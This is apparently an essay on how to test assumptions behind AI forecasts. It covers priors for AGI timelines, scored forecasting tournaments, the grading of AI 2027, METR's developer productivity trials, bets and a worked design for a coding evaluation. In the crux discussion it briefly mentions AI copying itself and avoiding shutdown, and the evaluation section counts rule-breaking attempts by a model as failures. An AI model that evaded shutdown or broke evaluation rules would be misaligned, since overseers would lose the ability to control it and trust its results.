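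Fifteen of the 18 dates (83%) fall before 2030, but that share depends on which options the analyst included, so it isn't the probability of reaching the target by then. Without the slowing curves it would be 11 out of 12 (92%), and without the accelerating ones 9 out of 12 (75%). None of the combinations includes a plateau, so even close agreement among them would not be evidence against one.

### Checking what a prior predicts

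A prior is often hard to judge directly, especially when it concerns something nobody can observe, such as the yearly chance of inventing AGI. In a prior predictive check, people work out what the prior implies about observable events and decide whether they would have believed those implications before seeing the data.

Take the prior behind Laplace's rule, in which every constant yearly chance p of AGI from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and start it in 1956. For a given p, the chance of ten years without AGI is (1 − p)¹⁰. Averaging over all values of p gives

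∫₀¹ (1 − p)¹⁰ dp = 1/11

The prior therefore implies the 91% chance of AGI within ten years (1 − 1/11) that Davidson rejected. Few people in 1956 would have accepted that figure either. Even Herbert Simon, one of the field's great optimists, predicted in 1965 that machines would take up to twenty years to be able to do any work a person can.

The prior is a strong assumption about dates because it gives a 50% probability to yearly chances above one half, even though it weights every value of p equally. A prior with Davidson's first-trial probability of 1/300 implies only about a 3% chance within ten years.

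Once the data are in, the same calculation can reveal that they conflict with the prior. In 1980 the statistician George Box proposed a check of this kind, in which an analyst calculates how probable such an extreme result was under the prior and the model together. Under the uniform prior, 64 years without AGI had a probability of 1/65, or about 1.5%. Bayes' rule still gives a probability for the following year, but that probability doesn't show how badly the prior predicted the past.

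A conflict between assumptions and data does not show which of them is wrong. Nobody doubts that AGI did not exist in 2020, so in this case the prior or the assumption of a constant yearly chance must be wrong. When a test score is surprising, the data might be wrong too, which is the Duhem problem again.

A prior also gains only weak support from not conflicting with the evidence. A first-trial probability of 1/300 gives 64 years of failure to build AGI a probability of 82%, and 1/3000 gives it 98%. Both priors are consistent with that history, although the second gives AGI a much lower chance in the following decades.

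A more basic weakness of prior predictive checks is that people have to decide which predictions are believable. Someone who rejected the 91% in 1956 would have relied on a largely untested sense of how hard AI was. A forecaster can also keep adjusting her prior until it implies a date she finds respectable, and then present that date as the model's result. She can guard against this by writing down, before she calculates any predictions, which ones she would reject.

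## Testing assumptions against outcomes and opponents

People have tested assumptions about AI in three ways. They have compared written forecasts with what happened. Forecasters and their opponents have looked for questions that would change both their minds, and researchers have run experiments on beliefs that hardly anyone disputes.

### Scoring old forecasts

In 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were either experts in a relevant field or "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

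| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters by more, but overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Assuming that new technology always arrives later than people hope would have led to good forecasts about hydrogen but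 bad ones about AI in mathematics.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This comparison partly tests the maxim that trends usually continue, which normally goes untested. But many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favours both rules.

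The institute has since started a standing panel of 339 experts to answer questions about AI roughly every month (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The panel's median forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming-contest problems, was 14%, but the best score had reached 33% by 2026. The benchmark has more than one set of problems, so the forecast and the score may not be strictly comparable.

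Some forecasters grade their own predictions. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025. A hit rate alone does not show how good a forecaster is, because anyone can raise it by making safer predictions.

### How much a track record shows

In the tournament, the experts gave the four AI results higher probabilities than the superforecasters did, by factors of 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. All four results probably have the same main cause: language models improved faster than people expected. Someone who had already seen the MATH result would have found the other three much less surprising. If the four results count as one, the likelihood ratio in favour of the experts' view of AI is only between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the factors would give a ratio of about 65 to 1, but only if the results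 were independent.

Even that ratio concerns only the speed of AI progress. Views about AI's dangers also depend on what goals AI systems will develop and how well society will respond, and none of the four results tested either. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks.

Rare events can make a record misleading too. The essay *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* describes a hypothetical world with a 2% chance of a catastrophe such as a pandemic. If that is the chance each year, there is an 82% probability that ten years will pass without one, in which case a forecaster who always says 0% will score better than one who correctly says 2%. Even if the first pandemic arrives in the fiftieth year, their Brier scores will barely differ, with squared errors adding up to 1.00 for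 the forecaster who said 0% and 0.98 for the one who said 2%.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* includes many dates and figures, which made it easier to grade than most scenarios. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated how fast the world was moving compared with the scenario. If the scenario allows 12 months for a change and it takes 18, the pace is 67%. The overall estimate was about 65%, but some of the scenario's predictions had been too cautious.

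| Prediction in AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that in October |
| Leading company's annualised revenue of $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |

Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a 2025 survey whose respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year. It reached 81%. The benchmark may explain part of this error, since a model could not have reached 85% without passing some of the tasks that OpenAI's audit found to be broken. Respondents also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

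The overall grade depends on how the group combined the predictions. It averaged over categories because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which it considered less informative than ability. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. The grade for time horizons depends on which prediction is used. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace on a typical path from the model behind the scenario, but at only 66% of the pace on the group's published graph, which contained an error.

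In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate from 65% to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as a working figure. It had also dropped older predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, and changed how it graded AI's effect on research, so the rise alone does not show that progress sped up. One of the larger misses was the scenario's prediction that China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026. The group has seen no sign of this.

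The group converts the pace into a date by dividing the scenario's predicted wait by the pace. It published AI 2027 in April 2025, and the scenario has automated coding arriving at the start of 2027, 1.75 years later. At 75% of the predicted pace, the wait becomes 2.33 years, which gives mid-2027. A pace of 65% gives the end of 2027, and 90% gives March 2027. This method assumes that the world is following the scenario's path at a different speed. It gives a date for any pace above zero, so it cannot show that automated coding will never arrive.

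The grades also leave out claims that nobody knows how to measure. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* pointed out that the group could check benchmarks and revenue, but not whether a model had the goals its developers intended.

### Sceptics and worried forecasters work together

Some disagreements will have no outcome to score for decades. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find evidence that would count for or against each side's view. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one that ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts. It found the worried experts through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community. Participants read background material, argued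 online and by video, and estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover.

The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not credit their changes to arguments they had heard during the project. The two groups stayed far apart even though the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median worried participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

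The participants also searched for "cruxes", questions that would mostly have answers by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer to one of the best questions would narrow the median pair's gap of 22.7 percentage points by about 1.2 points, or about 5%.

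Probability theory limits how much any such question can achieve. A consistent forecaster cannot expect the answer to move her forecast in a particular direction, because if she did, she should already have changed it. Suppose both sides think an event is 30% likely. A worried forecaster who gives the disputed outcome a 20% chance might go to 34% if the event happens and 14% if it does not, but the average of these, 0.3 × 34 + 0.7 × 14, is still 20. The sceptic's average also stays the same, so the average gap between them does not change.

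The gap between two forecasters can shrink on average only if they disagree about how likely the event is. If the worried forecaster thinks it 60% likely, her risk estimate might rise from 20% to 25% if it happens and fall to 12.5% if it doesn't. A sceptic who gives the event a 10% chance would expect her estimate to end at about 14% on average. In the study, different expectations about what would happen by 2030 explained little of the disagreement.

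The sceptics and the worried participants made some similar long-run forecasts. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the median worried participant gave 40%. Very bad outcomes included large falls in population or wellbeing as well as extinction. But the groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

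The institute found that the two groups had reached these dates from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from cases in which a more intelligent species had driven others to extinction, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. Each group chose a reference class without a test of whether AI belongs in it.

The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. A commenter on the institute's summary suggested that this might not reflect temperament, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. Neither commenter had counted how often such arguments fail, but researchers could do so by collecting old multi-step forecasts and checking how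 they turned out.

One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Participants may have been sensibly deferring to well-informed people, or their beliefs about AI risk may depend partly on loyalty. The study could not distinguish between these explanations because it had only 22 participants, who were chosen for their strong disagreement.

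### The developers who expected to speed up

In early 2025, few people doubted that AI tools helped programmers work faster. Earlier experiments had found time savings of 21% and 56%, though on artificial tasks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's test of this belief on real work. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for that task.

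| Source | Change in time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more (confidence interval 2% to 39% more) |

The developers predicted fairly well how long each task would take, with correlations of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times. They misjudged only AI's effect on their speed, and finishing the tasks hardly changed their minds. Screen recordings showed that when they could use AI, they spent less time writing code and searching for information, but more time writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it.

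A reader who still believed that AI speeds up programming could attribute the slowdown to the trial's conditions. The developers may have lacked practice, since only 44% had previously used the study's main AI tool, the code editor Cursor, or they may have used AI more than usual because they were in an experiment. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other ten. Lack of practice was among the unclear ones, although developers who had already used Cursor slowed down about as much as the others. The five with support included the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, the size of those projects, and the unreliability of the AI, whose suggestions developers accepted less than 44% of the time.

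Sceptics could cite the result as evidence that benchmarks exaggerate how useful AI is, while people who expected rapid progress could answer that it concerned experts working on familiar code with models that would soon be out of date. Becker and colleagues accepted cautious versions of both points. They thought AI might be less capable in practice than benchmarks suggested, but warned against applying the slowdown to other settings or later models.

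The trial also affected the grade for AI 2027. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project (2026) explained that it had published the scenario before the trial's results were out and had overestimated how much AI helped programmers in early 2025. Its estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the start of the year. The group admitted that progress on this measure was behind its forecast, but argued that the measured pace understated how much AI's help had grown during 2025.

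### The follow-up and the missing tasks

METR began a second trial with newer AI tools in August 2025 and reported the results the following February (METR 2026). The data covered more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. The blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) objects to people who reported the 18% as a finding that AI makes developers more productive, because METR itself considered the data unreliable.

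The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made it harder to keep people who liked using AI.

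Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. Across all ten, AI would save 27%. If she leaves those four out of a trial because she would hate to do them by hand, the measured saving would be only 5%.

METR therefore thinks its figures are probably too low, and its *Progress Report* (2026) says the data suggest a "material acceleration" from recent models. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data and found speedups of 5% to 25%, depending on how it weighted tasks and developers. The direction of the bias is plausible, but METR's belief that AI now helps more rests partly on what participants told it, and the first trial found that developers can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

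Forecasts that rely on staff surveys have the same weakness. The AI Futures Project cites surveys at Anthropic in which reported coding speed with AI rose from 1.25 to 4 times normal in seven months. It subtracts one from each figure to get the gain from AI, which rose from 0.25 to 3, or more than three doublings. It argues that exaggeration would have little effect on this growth unless the exaggeration was itself growing.

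That holds if people exaggerate the gain by a constant factor, but they may exaggerate their total speed instead. In METR's first trial, tasks took developers 1.19 times as long with AI, but the developers thought they took 0.80 times as long, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing both survey figures by 1.5 gives 0.83 and 2.7. The first is a slowdown, so the gain starts below zero and has no doubling time. Nobody knows whether Anthropic's staff exaggerate to the same degree.

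To reduce the selection problem, METR is considering running shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same tasks. Fixed tasks would stop developers from leaving out the tasks AI helps with most, but they would be less like the developers' normal work.

### Committing before the result

In the developer trial, participants had to define their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI. Researchers can do something similar by preregistering a study, which means publishing their hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the data. This makes it harder to change either one to fit the results. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied large American trials of heart disease treatments. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main measure. After researchers had to register that measure in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other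 changes may also have contributed to this large drop.

A few writers on AI have stated in advance what results would show they were wrong. In *The Validation Crisis*, a self-published audit of AGI forecasts, Saks (2026) predicted that his method would widen one forecast's uncertainty range by a factor of at least 2.3. The factor was 1.285, and he reported the failure prominently. His threshold came from intuition, and preregistering it did not make it better founded, but it let readers see that he was wrong. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, and lists in advance what evidence would reverse each grade.

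Blind analysis constrains physicists more, because they cannot see the answer while they work. In the Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, two people outside the team set a clock to a secret frequency. The researchers could not calculate the muon's magnetism until they learned that frequency in 2021, so they could not stop looking for errors when the answer seemed right. In 2010, managers at the gravitational-wave detectors LIGO and Virgo secretly added a fake signal to the data to test whether the team's methods could detect one. The team spent months analysing it and drafted a paper before learning that it was not real.

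The AI Futures Project says its members tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs for their 2026 timelines, though one of them saw the results of a simplified model first. The group's three methods gave similar dates, which made one member slightly more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had chosen them.

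Bets add a penalty for being wrong. In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued about how suddenly AI would advance, and looked for a prediction on which they differed. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Christiano gave less than 8%. Christiano wrote beforehand that if it happened, Yudkowsky would deserve one "bit" of credit, which means doubling the odds in favour of his view. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. This was a clear success for Yudkowsky, but doubling the odds does little to settle a dispute about the whole future of AI.

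Bets also need precise terms. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its author's prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The prediction seemed to have clearly failed after AI systems proved dozens of theorems, but the author then found the outcome more ambiguous. Some outcomes are unsuitable for bets whatever the terms. Nobody can collect winnings after human extinction, and *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* notes that a prize for predicting unimaginable wealth would be worth little to the winner if that wealth arrived.

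### An example for an AI test

Suppose a model has solved 80% of an old, public set of coding tasks. One evaluator thinks the model can repair unfamiliar code, while another thinks it remembers the published repairs. They commission 100 new tasks that take skilled people about as long as the old ones, and keep them off the internet. Before running the model, they write down which results each explanation rules out, meaning those that would have a probability of 5% or less if it were true.

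| Explanation | Result it forbids |
|---|---|
| The model can repair unfamiliar code | It solves fewer than 40% of the new tasks |
| The model remembers published repairs | It solves more than 60% of the new tasks |
| The new tests are unfair | At least 95% of correct repairs by engineers pass |

The last row lets them check the test separately. They agree to discard any result if fewer than 95% of the engineers' correct repairs pass, or if the tests accept repairs the engineers broke on purpose. They also fix the prompt, the computing budget and the number of attempts, and decide to count any attempt that breaks the rules as a failure. Whether to count such attempts as failures made a great difference to METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

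Next they choose a scoring rule. It should be "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best average score by stating their true beliefs. METR's payments to experts in the developer trial were not proper, as Becker and colleagues acknowledged. Most experts earned $50 × (1 − error²), with a minimum of zero, so once an error exceeded 1, a larger one did not reduce the payment. The two evaluators use the Brier score (lower is better), summed over three possible results.

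| Share of new tasks solved | Her probability | His probability | Her score if this happens | His score if this happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 5% | 75% | 1.505 | 0.105 |
| 40% to 60% | 20% | 20% | 1.205 | 1.205 |
| Above 60% | 75% | 5% | 0.105 | 1.505 |

They could also bet on the result. If he pays her $60 for a result above 60% and she pays him $40 for any other result, each expects to gain $35 based on their own probabilities.

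Some of the marking may need human judgment, for instance to decide whether an attempt broke the rules. The markers should not know whether a repair came from the model or an engineer, or what either evaluator predicted.

If the model solves 68 of the 100 tasks, the result is 15 times as probable on her forecast as on his. A reader who started with even odds should then give her explanation a probability of about 94%, and one who started at 10 to 1 in favor of his should give hers 60%. Chance alone typically moves the score by about five points, so a result of 61% would be less convincing than the table implies. The evaluators could agree in advance to run more tasks if the score falls near a boundary.

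If the model solves 52 tasks, the odds do not change, since both gave that range a 20% probability. If he then argues that the new tasks were too similar to the old ones, he should write down how far the score will fall on less similar tasks before anyone runs them.
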